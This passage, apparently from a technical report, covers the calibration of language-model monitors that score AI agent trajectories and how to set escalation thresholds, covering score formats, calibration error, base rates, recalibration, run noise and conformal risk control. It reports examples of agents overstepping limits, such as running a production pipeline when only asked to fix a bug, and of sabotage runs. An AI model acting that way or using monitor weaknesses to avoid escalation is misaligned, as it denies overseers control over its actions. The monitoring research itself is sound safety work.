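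Averaging a monitor's five yes/no answers helps only because the answers vary between runs. This variation produces intermediate scores, so a case that gets three yeses out of five ranks between cases that get all yeses and cases that get none.

Another way to get finer scores is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score and take their weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k k\,p(k).$$

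In the deployment-script case, the model gave 55% to "7", 30% to "6" and 15% to "8", so the weighted average is 6.85. Averaging gives a nearly continuous score from a coarse scale and removes the randomness of sampling the score, but not of sampling the reasoning before it. The method requires token probabilities, which some companies hide for their reasoning models. Some models also write "10" as two tokens, so the software must avoid counting part of the probability of a 10 as a 1.

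A threshold of 7 on a 1–10 scale may not be equivalent to 70 on a 1–100 scale, because changing the scale can change how an LLM judge grades. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had the same judges grade the same texts on different scales. The grades agreed well across scales on fairly objective tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less on open-ended ones, such as rating the quality of a summary, especially for weaker judges. None of these tasks involved agents.

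### Round numbers

Judges use only a few of the values on a long scale. Storf and colleagues kept the 1–10 scale partly because models scoring from 1 to 100 tend to give multiples of five. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *The Format is the Filter*, using three judges that rated 15,406 chatbot answers without reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values. Multiples of five made up 74.7% of the scores from one judge, 95.9% from another and 99.6% from the third.

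Counting the values still overstates how fine the scale is, because a judge may use some of them only once or twice. Gondara and colleagues therefore computed the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score, and took the inverse of that chance as the effective number of levels. If ten scores were equally common, two answers would tie 10% of the time, which gives ten effective levels.

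| Format | Chance of a tie | Effective number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 |

The 0–100 scale therefore had effectively two or three times as many levels as the 1–5 scale, although it nominally has about twenty times as many. Some statistics hide the effect of tied scores. Yes/no was the best format for two of the three judges under Kendall's tau-b, a common rank correlation that adjusts for ties, but the worst for two under a version without that adjustment.

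A monitor probably has even fewer useful levels, since most traffic is harmless and scores at the bottom of the scale. Suppose 0.2% of harmless trajectories score 8 or more and another 1.5% score 7. Flagging scores of 8 or more gives a false positive rate of 0.2%, and lowering the threshold to 7 raises it to 1.7%, so no threshold gives 1%.

Training can make the clustering worse. Storf and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 as a monitor, with a target score of 1 for every harmless trajectory and 10 for every bad one. At the highest learning rate they tried, about 87% of its scores on held-out trajectories became a 1 or a 10, which made it nearly a yes/no monitor again, and its partial AUROC fell after an early peak. A much lower learning rate avoided this and raised partial AUROC on the held-out trajectories from 0.866 to 0.897.

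### Calibration of a probability

To check a monitor's probabilities, a tester sorts labelled trajectories into bins by score and computes the share of bad ones in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the bin's average score. For a well-calibrated monitor, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the monitor's probabilities are too high.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

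$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\text{share bad}_b-\text{average score}_b\rvert,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ trajectories. Suppose a monitor gives 0.9 to 100 trajectories, of which 60 are bad, and 0.1 to 300, of which 30 are bad. The first bin is off by 0.3 and the second is exactly right, so the ECE is $0.25\times0.3=0.075$.

A low ECE doesn't make a monitor useful. On a test set in which half the trajectories are bad, a monitor that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score does penalize this monitor. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a bad trajectory and 0 for a harmless one, so the constant monitor gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 0. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the Brier score combines calibration with how well the scores separate easy cases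 from hard ones.

Real models can also be fairly well calibrated and still miss many harmful texts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested open-weight models on about 1,400 short texts, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.127, but it missed 54% of the harmful texts.

The reverse happens with guard models, which developers train to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. To get a probability from a guard, researchers take its raw scores for the two label words and rescale them to add up to 1. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this for nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found that they were generally overconfident. The lowest average ECE of any guard was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. The problem persists in *Safety Reconstructed*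 (2026), where Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but gave less reliable probabilities than a new guard, whose average ECE was 8.75%.

These studies measure how often a guard's "safe" or "unsafe" verdict is right at a given confidence level. A monitor's suspicion score should instead match the probability that the trajectory is bad. Guards also classify short texts, so their error rates don't apply to monitors that score whole trajectories.

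### Stated scores and token probabilities

A model can state its confidence as a number in its answer, or a program can read the probability of the label token. Hu compared the two in six general-purpose models. Stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was better calibrated in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.189 for stated confidence and 0.368 for token probabilities. But token probabilities ranked the models' errors better, so they were the better guide to which texts a person should check.

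The poor calibration of the token probabilities was also easy to improve. Adjusting one parameter per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the order of the probabilities. For five of the six models, even a 2.8-fold reduction would bring the ECE of the token probabilities below that of the unadjusted stated confidence.

The difference in ranking is largest when false alarms must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on nine sets of safe and unsafe texts, with reasoning on and off. The table gives the average share of unsafe texts the model caught at a 1% false positive rate.

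| Source of the score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 10.0% | 15.5% |

With reasoning off, the stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine sets. Yet the two kinds of score ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues suspect that the stated confidence failed because its values are coarse. If more than 1% of the safe texts get the highest value the model ever states, every threshold that flags anything exceeds the 1% limit on false positives.

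Reasoning hurt the token probabilities for a different reason. It can push right and wrong verdicts alike towards certainty, so that the scores no longer show which verdicts to doubt. In one example, the probability that a safe text was "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the model's reasoning to 99% at the end. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a guard for images and text gave probabilities of 0 or 1 for 99.8% of items after reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only the label had an ECE of 4.3%.

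Reasoning may still help an agent monitor. Chegini and colleagues found that it improved overall accuracy. In a related test, where QwQ-32B checked answers about COVID-19 against source texts, reasoning raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Judging a long trajectory is closer to that task than to judging a single rude message. Apollo Research's prompt tests on coding agents also favoured written reasoning.

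The results also don't contradict the strong performance of the 1–10 scale, because Storf and colleagues compared it with yes/no answers, not with the probability of a yes, and averaged detection over false positive rates up to 20%. None of these studies compares stated scores with token probabilities for an agent monitor at a false positive rate of 1% or below.

### Sixteen judges on one severity scale

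For severity, the usual measure of calibration is mean absolute error, the average distance from a reference score. A monitor that scores every trajectory exactly one point too high has a mean absolute error of 1 but a perfect rank correlation with the reference scores.

Apollo Research's comparison of 16 models used both measures. Apollo started from real coding sessions, had a language model insert a failure of a chosen kind and severity into each, and filtered out implausible results, which left 2,904 trajectories. Each judge scored full trajectories from 1 to 10. Apollo told each judge which kind of failure to grade, but not what the editing model had inserted or where.

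Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation with the reference, 0.90. GPT-5.5's rank correlation was slightly lower, and its mean absolute error of 0.90 points was about the same as Opus 4.8's. Even the best judges were therefore off by almost a point on average, which is enough to move many cases across a threshold. A single judge's error could differ by as much as 0.9 points between kinds of failure. Nearly every judge scored unauthorised deletions most accurately, and most scored ignored instructions least accurately.

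Apollo describes two trajectories on which the judges disagreed widely. In one, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent ran the full production pipeline, changing production data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, the agent committed a website token to a configuration file and correctly noted that such tokens are public by design.

| Judge | Production pipeline (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
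|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | not given | 8 |

With a threshold of 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 would escalate only the serious case. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the serious case higher but would escalate neither. With a threshold of 5, they would escalate only the serious one. No threshold would separate the two cases for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, which gave both the same score.

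Sonnet 4.6 noticed the violation in the first case but gave it a low score because the fix was correct, the pipeline finished without errors and the system was internal. Apollo found that Claude models often identify a violation and then discount it heavily when the work looks local or internal, or when the agent has only planned the action. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discount the least. GPT-5.4 Nano infers worst-case scenarios from routine actions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often scores violations as production incidents regardless of context. Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to excuse behaviour that nobody explicitly prohibited. In the deployment-script case, a Claude monitor might therefore lower its score much more than a GPT monitor would because the repository is private.

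A pipeline of language models produced the reference scores, as in Apollo's prompt tests. The pipeline reviewed each trajectory over several rounds, with access to the details of the inserted failure. Apollo adjusted it until the scores matched its staff's judgment in 99 of 100 hand-checked cases. A judge therefore does well by agreeing with other language models, and one that resembles the pipeline's models may have an advantage, as Apollo's warning about circularity implies.

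The pipeline's knowledge of where the failure is may also affect the reference scores. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 consistently scored the same trajectories higher than the other judges did, but their average scores were still at or below the reference. Either the leading judges are all somewhat lenient, or graders tend to score a failure more harshly when they already know where it is. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the judges differ from one another than of which judge's scores are at the right level. It is weakest at the top of the scale, because only 45 trajectories had a reference score of 10.

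### The same score at a different base rate

A probability that is accurate on a test set can be far too high in deployment, because bad trajectories are much rarer there. Suppose a test set has 1,000 bad trajectories and 1,000 harmless ones, and a monitor gives a certain score to 80 of the bad ones and 20 of the harmless ones. On this test set, a trajectory with that score has an 80% chance of being bad.

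Now suppose that one trajectory in a thousand is bad. A million trajectories then include 1,000 bad ones and 999,000 harmless ones. If the monitor still gives this score to 8% of bad trajectories and 2% of harmless ones, 80 bad trajectories and 19,980 harmless ones receive it. The chance that a trajectory with this score is bad is $80/20{,}060$, or about 0.4%.

The monitor hasn't become any worse at telling the two groups apart. Bad trajectories are still four times as likely as harmless ones to get the score, and the AUROC is the same. In terms of odds,

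$$\text{odds after the score}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{harmless})}.$$

On the test set, the score raises the odds that a trajectory is bad from 1:1 to 4:1, and in deployment it raises them from 1:999 to 4:999. For the score to indicate an 80% chance that a trajectory is bad in deployment, bad trajectories would have to be about 4,000 times as likely as harmless ones to receive it.

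This calculation assumes that harmless runs and sabotage runs each look the same in deployment as in the test. If testers chose harmless runs that were hard to tell from sabotage, and real harmless runs are mostly routine, then a high score in deployment is stronger evidence of sabotage than calculated. If real sabotage is subtler than the sabotage in the test, a high score is weaker evidence than calculated.

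A related problem appears when a predictor is applied to new agents. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined forecasts made partway through a run about whether an agent would succeed at its task. For agents outside the calibration data, the forecasts of failure had an average probability of 96%, but only 85% of those runs failed. These forecasts tended to overstate the chance of failure more for new agents that succeeded more often. The predictor forecast task success, not misbehaviour, but a monitor calibrated on older agents could be similarly miscalibrated for newer ones.

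Rare events also make ECE a poor measure on real traffic. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.8 to one trajectory in a thousand, only 5% of those trajectories are bad, and all its other scores are accurate. Its ECE is $0.001\times0.75=0.00075$, which looks excellent, even though the 0.8 score is sixteen times the true rate. A tester should look at the high-scoring bins separately.

The base rate can change which monitor is best. When Hu gave misses and false alarms equal weight, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted error if at most 5% of texts were harmful, because it flagged fewer harmless texts than the other monitors, although it missed more than half of the harmful ones. That ranking would not hold for a company that considers a missed case of sabotage far worse than an unnecessary review.

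### Recalibration

Recalibration leaves the monitor alone and translates its scores into better ones. Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve to labelled cases:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $s$ is the monitor's score and $p$ is the estimated probability that the trajectory is bad. The fit chooses $a$, which sets how steeply the probability rises, and $b$, which shifts the whole curve. If the score is already a probability, $s$ is usually the logarithm of its odds.

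Hu used a simpler version, temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes is Platt scaling with $b=0$. It divides the log-odds by a constant, which ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. At 9.0, a probability of 99.9% becomes about 68%. This temperature is applied to finished scores and is separate from the sampling temperature. Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in the base rate because it always leaves 50% at 50%. Correcting for such a change requires shifting $b$, by about −6.9 when the share of bad trajectories falls from a half to one in a thousand.

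Isotonic fitting assumes only that the probability of a trajectory being bad never falls as the score rises. It starts from the share of bad trajectories at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose shares are out of order. If 3% of the 6s and 2% of the 7s were bad, both would get a value in between. For a monitor with ten possible scores, the result is a table with ten rows. Isotonic fitting can follow shapes that a logistic curve would miss, but it needs more data.

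Both methods need labelled bad trajectories, which are scarce. If one trajectory in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 50,000 contains about 50 bad ones, spread over all the scores. Labelling that sample would take about 86,000 hours at the 103 minutes per transcript that Scale AI's annotators needed. Reviewers' verdicts on escalated cases are easier to get, but they don't cover scores below the threshold, so the team would also need to review a random sample of lower-scoring cases. A team can also fit the curve on artificial failures and then adjust for the base rate, if the artificial failures resemble the real ones.

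Liu and colleagues tested contextual calibration, a method that needs no labels. It gives the model an input with no content, measures the model's bias towards "unsafe", and corrects for it. This worked well for guards that classify prompts, but temperature scaling worked better for those that classify responses. It isn't clear what a trajectory with no content would be, and the method can't supply the base rate.

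Recalibration can remove an offset that affects all trajectories alike. If a new prompt wording raises every score by a point, refitting shifts the calibration curve by a point. But the curve depends only on the score, so it can't correct a bias that depends on the content, such as discounting internal work. Recalibration can't fix the ranking either, because a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order. Nor can any curve separate trajectories with the same score, such as the production pipeline and the public token, which both got a 7 from GPT-5.5.

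Calibration does not remove run noise either. If a 6 translates to 2% and a 7 to 5%, a trajectory that alternates between 6 and 7 will alternate between 2% and 5%. The fitted curve accounts for the noise on average by rising less steeply. Suppose again that, without run noise, bad trajectories would score 8 on average and harmless ones 5, with a standard deviation of 1 point in each group, and that the two groups are equally large. A score of 7.5 would then mean a 95% chance that the trajectory is bad. Run noise with a standard deviation of 1 point lowers that chance to 82%. A team that fits its curve to single runs and later switches to the average of many runs therefore has to refit the curve to the averaged scores. Otherwise, it would read a 7.5 as 82% when it now means nearly 95%.

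## Setting an escalation threshold on a noisy score

A team can set an escalation threshold without knowing what probability or severity a score of 7 represents. It needs a large sample of harmless trajectories and has to decide how many false alarms its reviewers can read.

### A quantile of harmless scores

The team first runs the monitor on the harmless trajectories, exactly as it will run in deployment. It then chooses a false positive budget, say 1%, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of those trajectories reach. With 10,000 trajectories, this is the hundredth-highest score, also called the 99th percentile. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas in long documents, sets its 1% threshold this way from 80,000 documents by human writers.

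The acceptable false positive rate usually depends on how much time reviewers have. If agents produce 100,000 trajectories a day and reviewers can read 50, the rate can be at most about 0.05%.

Only the order of the scores matters, so the method works even if every score is far too high as a probability. It also allows for run-to-run noise, because each score in the sample already contains one draw of it. The share of harmless trajectories above the threshold will therefore be about right in deployment, although different trajectories may cross it on each run. But the threshold is valid only for the model, prompt, scoring method and kind of traffic that produced the sample. For example, a threshold fitted to averages of several runs is too low for single runs, which produce more extreme scores.

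Misbehaviour is rare, so a random sample of traffic is mostly harmless. But if a team treats the whole sample as harmless, the few bad trajectories in it can push the threshold too high, because they tend to get high scores. METR's MALT dataset includes 1,014 runs that people reviewed and found benign, and 8,229 more that METR presumes benign with an expected labelling error of 6%, or roughly 490 mislabelled runs. A threshold that flags 1% of the unreviewed runs would sit at about the 82nd-highest score, and most of the top 82 could be runs that the monitor ought to catch. Company traffic probably contains far fewer bad runs, but the team should still read the highest-scoring trajectories in its sample before it fixes the threshold.

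### The chance that one run escalates a case

Suppose a trajectory's score averages $m$ over many runs, and the run noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The score on one run is then $m+sZ$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The monitor escalates the case if $m+sZ\ge t$, where $t$ is the threshold, which is the same as $Z\ge(t-m)/s$. The chance of this is

$$P(\text{escalate})=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-m}{s}\right),$$

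where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. With a threshold of 7, an average score of 6.5 and noise of 0.8 points, $(7-6.5)/0.8=0.625$, and the chance is about 27%. Two runs would disagree $2\times0.27\times0.73\approx39\%$ of the time.

| Average score | Escalated, noise 0.8 | Flip rate, noise 0.8 | Escalated, noise 0.4 | Flip rate, noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
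| 5 | 0.6% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 11% | 19% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 6.5 | 27% | 39% | 11% | 19% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 73% | 39% | 89% | 19% |
| 8 | 89% | 19% | 99.4% | 1% |

Halving the noise narrows the band of unstable cases but does nothing for a case whose average lies exactly on the threshold.

The same pattern appears in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which tested a judge of chatbot answers, not a monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. Its verdict never changed on 40 of the pairs. On the other ten, the flip rate was 32.2%, so the overall rate was 6.4%. A yes-or-no monitor with a flip rate of 32% on a case would escalate it in about 20% or 80% of runs. By the formula, such a case lies a little less than one standard deviation of run noise from the threshold.

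The formula assumes normally distributed noise, but real noise may be distributed quite differently. In the deployment-script case, where the opening of the reasoning largely determines the score, the scores could form two clusters with little in between. Noise also can't push a score past the end of the scale.

Integer scores are a more common problem, because two trajectories can have the same average and the same spread but very different chances of escalation:

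| Share of runs with a score of | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average | Standard deviation | Escalated at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A (invented) | 0% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 6.5 | 0.81 | 30% |
| Trajectory B (invented) | 15% | 25% | 55% | 5% | 6.5 | 0.81 | 60% |

The formula would give 27% for both. If the monitor behaves as though it rounds an underlying assessment to the nearest whole number, any assessment of 6.5 or more produces a score of at least 7. The formula should then use 6.5 as the threshold, which raises the chance in the first example from 27% to 50%. With integer scores, it's safer to skip the formula and count how many runs reach 7. Twenty runs are enough to estimate a 27% chance to within about 10 percentage points and to tell a borderline case from a settled one.

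### When ties leave no suitable threshold

With integer scores, there may be no threshold that gives the desired false positive rate. In the earlier example, where 0.2% of harmless trajectories score 8 or more and 1.5% score 7, a team with a 1% budget must choose between a threshold of 8, which escalates 0.2% of them, and a threshold of 7, which escalates 1.7%.

The team can choose a threshold of 8, which protects the reviewers from overload but leaves most of their time unused. It can also escalate every trajectory that scores 8 or more and a random 53% of those that score 7. This meets the 1% budget on average, but nearly half of the bad trajectories that score 7 go unread. It is better to rank the 7s by a second number, such as a severity score or the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, because any number that carries some information about misbehaviour will do better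 than random selection. The team must then fit the threshold to the two numbers together.

Scores can tie even when they have many decimal places. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) tested a calibration method on credit-card fraud. Boosted trees, a common type of classifier, gave scores so close to the maximum that they could not separate transactions below a false positive rate of about 0.1%, so Berlin used a simpler model with better-spread scores. Language models that write a 0–100 score mostly in multiples of five would reach the same limit at a much higher false positive rate.

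### How far the threshold itself can be off

The threshold depends on which harmless examples are randomly sampled. A team that sets it at the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores is aiming for a 1% false positive rate, but the sample may by chance contain too few or too many high scores.

To calculate the size of this error, we can replace each score in the sample with the share of all harmless trajectories that would score higher. If there are no ties, these shares are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The true false positive rate at the $r$th-highest of $n$ scores is therefore the $r$th-smallest of $n$ such numbers, which follows a Beta$(r,\,n+1-r)$ distribution. At the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true rate averages almost exactly 1%, but 95% of samples give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100,000 harmless trajectories a day, a team that planned for 1,000 daily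 false alarms could get 500 or 1,700 every day until it refits the threshold.

Using ten times as many trajectories doesn't help if the team also makes the budget ten times smaller. *FARE* (2026), on detecting when a company has secretly swapped its image generator, calculates the range for the tenth-highest of 10,000 scores. For a target of 0.1%, the range is 0.048% to 0.171%, which is just as wide relative to the target. The relative width depends on the number of harmless scores above the threshold. With the fiftieth-highest of 10,000, the target is 0.5% and the range is 0.371% to 0.647%, which is narrower relative to the target.

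According to Berlin, a team needs about $4/(h^2p)$ harmless cases to estimate a false positive rate $p$ to within a relative error $h$.

| Target false positive rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

*IdeaLens* sets a threshold only when the expected number of false positives in the sample is at least 25, which by Berlin's rule means an error of up to about 40%. METR's 1,014 reviewed benign runs would support a rough threshold at a 1% false positive rate, but at 0.1% the threshold would depend on a single run. OpenAI's March disclosure implied at most one moderate-severity alert per ten thousand trajectories. To estimate a rate that low to within 25%, a company would have to score 640,000 harmless trajectories.

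These figures are calculated as if the trajectories were independent, but in agent data they often aren't. MALT's transcripts come from only 403 tasks. If one task tends to look suspicious, all of its runs score high, and the sample gives less information than the same number of independent trajectories would.

A team that must stay within its false-positive budget can use a stricter threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows how to choose one that keeps the true rate within the budget with 95% confidence. This takes at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% budget (because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05), 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold must be the highest harmless score. With 1,000 cases and a 1% budget, the team would use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. Its false-positive rate would then average about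 0.5%, but it would catch fewer bad trajectories.

That confidence accounts only for sampling error. In one of the paper's experiments, activation monitors watched an agent that had just read a malicious instruction in a tool's output. The thresholds should have kept the false alarm rate under 10%, but on new test cases it was between 18.7% and 20.0%. For the main monitor, sampling error would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases must have differed from the calibration cases.

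### The highest of many step scores

If a monitor escalates a trajectory when any step reaches the threshold, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps, even if the threshold is strict. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per step and 100 independent steps, $1-0.999^{100}\approx9.5\%$ of harmless trajectories trigger an alarm.

The true rate per trajectory depends on how the errors within a run are related. It would be only 0.1% if every run with a false alarm had one at every step, and 10% if no run ever had more than one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* derives these limits and points out that collecting more data on single steps can't narrow them, so the team has to look at whole trajectories.

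Run-to-run noise also raises the highest score. If an agent's run has 100 dull steps that would each average a 4, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the highest step score will be around 6, because the largest of 100 normal draws typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A single odd step in such a run can easily reach 7.

The remedy is to find the highest step score in each harmless trajectory and take the quantile of those scores. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, missed its 5% false-alarm target when its thresholds came from separate time windows, but met it on both test datasets when they came from whole trajectories.

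Even then, long runs are more likely to raise false alarms. A threshold with a 0.01% false positive rate per step flags 0.1% of harmless runs with 10 independent steps and 9.5% of those with 1,000. The overall rate may meet its target while nearly all the false alarms come from the longest runs. If agents start to take on longer tasks, the overall rate rises even though the monitor hasn't changed. Separate thresholds for short and long runs would help, but each would be estimated from a smaller sample. IdeaLens faced this trade-off with document formats. Its pooled sample could support a target as low as 0.03%, but the sample for a single format could support only 0.25%.

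### Why escalated cases score lower the second time

If a team reruns the monitor on the cases it has just escalated, their scores will usually fall, even if the monitor and the cases are unchanged. A case can reach the threshold because its average score is high or because noise raised its score on that run, so the escalated group includes many cases with positive noise. On the next run, the noise across the group averages zero.

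For normally distributed scores, the expected score on a rerun is

$$\mu+\text{ICC}\times(x-\mu),$$

where $x$ is the first score, $\mu$ is the average for that kind of trajectory and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between trajectories. Suppose harmless trajectories average 4, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between them and run noise of 0.8. The ICC is then about 0.69, and a harmless trajectory that scored 8 should average only 6.8 on further runs. The harmless trajectories that reach 7 average about 7.5 on the first run and 6.4 on the second, and only about 30% of them reach 7 again.

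On a rerun, bad trajectories also tend to score closer to their own group's average, which is higher than that of harmless trajectories. If that average is 8, a bad trajectory that first scored 7 will tend to score higher the second time. A lower score on a rerun is therefore weak evidence that a case was harmless, and isn't enough reason to discard the first score.

The effect can also bias a comparison between prompts. If a team tests a new wording only on last month's escalated cases, it will seem more lenient than the old one, even if the two are equally strict. The team can avoid this by comparing both wordings on a random sample of cases, or by rerunning the old wording on the escalated cases and using those scores instead of the original ones.

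Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for a similar illusion in an audit of 12 language models that graded student essays. On Brazilian practice essays with a 0–1000 scale, the models seemed to overrate weak writers, scoring the weakest fifth 62 points above the human graders on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. But the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a human marked too harshly, and any other grader would tend to score those higher. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on four sets of English essays that two people had graded separately, using one person's grades to sort the essays and the other's to measure the gap between human and model scores. The pattern remained on two sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth.

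### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). For false alarms it amounts to a small correction to the quantile. Let $k(t)$ be the number of harmless trajectories, out of $n$, that threshold $t$ would flag, and let $\epsilon$ be the budget. The team picks the lowest threshold for which

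$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1}\le\epsilon.$$

The added 1 counts the next harmless trajectory as if it were a false alarm. With 1,000 harmless trajectories and a 1% budget, the threshold may flag at most nine of them, since $10/1001$ is just under 1%. A 1% budget requires at least 99 harmless trajectories. With only 50, even a threshold that flags none of them gives $1/51$, or about 2%, so no threshold qualifies and the monitor can't escalate anything.

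To see why this works, suppose no scores are tied and a new harmless trajectory is ranked by score with the 1,000 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new one from the rest, it's equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, so its chance of being in the top ten is $10/1001$. This argument doesn't require normal scores, calibrated probabilities or a good monitor.

It requires the old and new trajectories to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A new agent, a new tool or a busy season can all break this assumption. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the general theorem, which covers any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the rule becomes more conservative. For instance, a team could limit wasted reviewing time instead of the number of false alarms.

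The guarantee also holds only on average over all the samples the team might have drawn. The threshold from this particular sample may not stay within 1%, and the range of roughly 0.5% to 1.7% applies almost unchanged. A stronger guarantee holds for, say, 95% of samples, but it requires a stricter threshold, much like moving from the tenth-highest score to the fifth.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied the method to monitors that watch a language model's output as it appears. In their system, sometimes called CRC Monitor, a second model scores the text after every step, and the first score to cross the threshold triggers an alarm. They count false alarms per whole output, so the calibration accounts for the many chances a long output has to trigger one.

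They tested it on step-by-step solutions to maths problems and on harmful text from chatbots, not on agents. For comparison they used e-valuator, a more elaborate method that learns from the whole history of scores. The simple threshold kept false alarms within the chosen budget on every dataset. One of the two versions of e-valuator exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on solutions from a small Mistral model. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives approximate results at a 20% budget:

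| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | CRC Monitor's alarm came after | e-valuator's alarm came after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the output | 40% |
| Wrong solutions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful text, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-team conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The last two rows show that a false-alarm guarantee implies little about detection. The FineHarm scores came from a model trained for that task, while the scores for the red-team conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, came from a general-purpose guard model. On the red-team conversations, the monitor stayed within its false-alarm limit but missed two thirds of the harmful ones. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths checker with the writing model's own token probabilities, which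 take no extra compute to obtain, detection at a 30% false-alarm budget fell from over 90% to around 50%. Budgets of 20% or 30% are also hundreds of times higher than a company with millions of trajectories could handle.

The same method can limit missed cases if the team has labelled bad trajectories. With 30 of them and a 10% limit on the miss rate, the threshold may miss at most two, since $3/31$ is just under 10%. The false positive rate then depends on how well the monitor separates bad trajectories from benign ones.

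### What a new model version does to a fixed threshold

No guarantee holds after a change of model, because the new model's scores aren't exchangeable with the old one's. The best measurements of such changes in LLM judges come from Sunkavalli's audit, in which each model graded 977 Brazilian essays three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The table gives the average change in score from one version to the next.

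| Old version | New version | Average change (0–1000 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could explain. They didn't all go in the same direction, even within the Sonnet family, so a team can't predict the next change from the last. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing. The same fraction of the range on a 1–10 scale would be 1.2 points.

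Sunkavalli predicted that scores would shift while the models' agreement with human graders stayed the same, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. The models graded essays and gave scores without reasoning, so the size of the shifts may not carry over to monitors. Each comparison also reflects the hosting service, not just the model. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so even a team that never wants to upgrade may have to.

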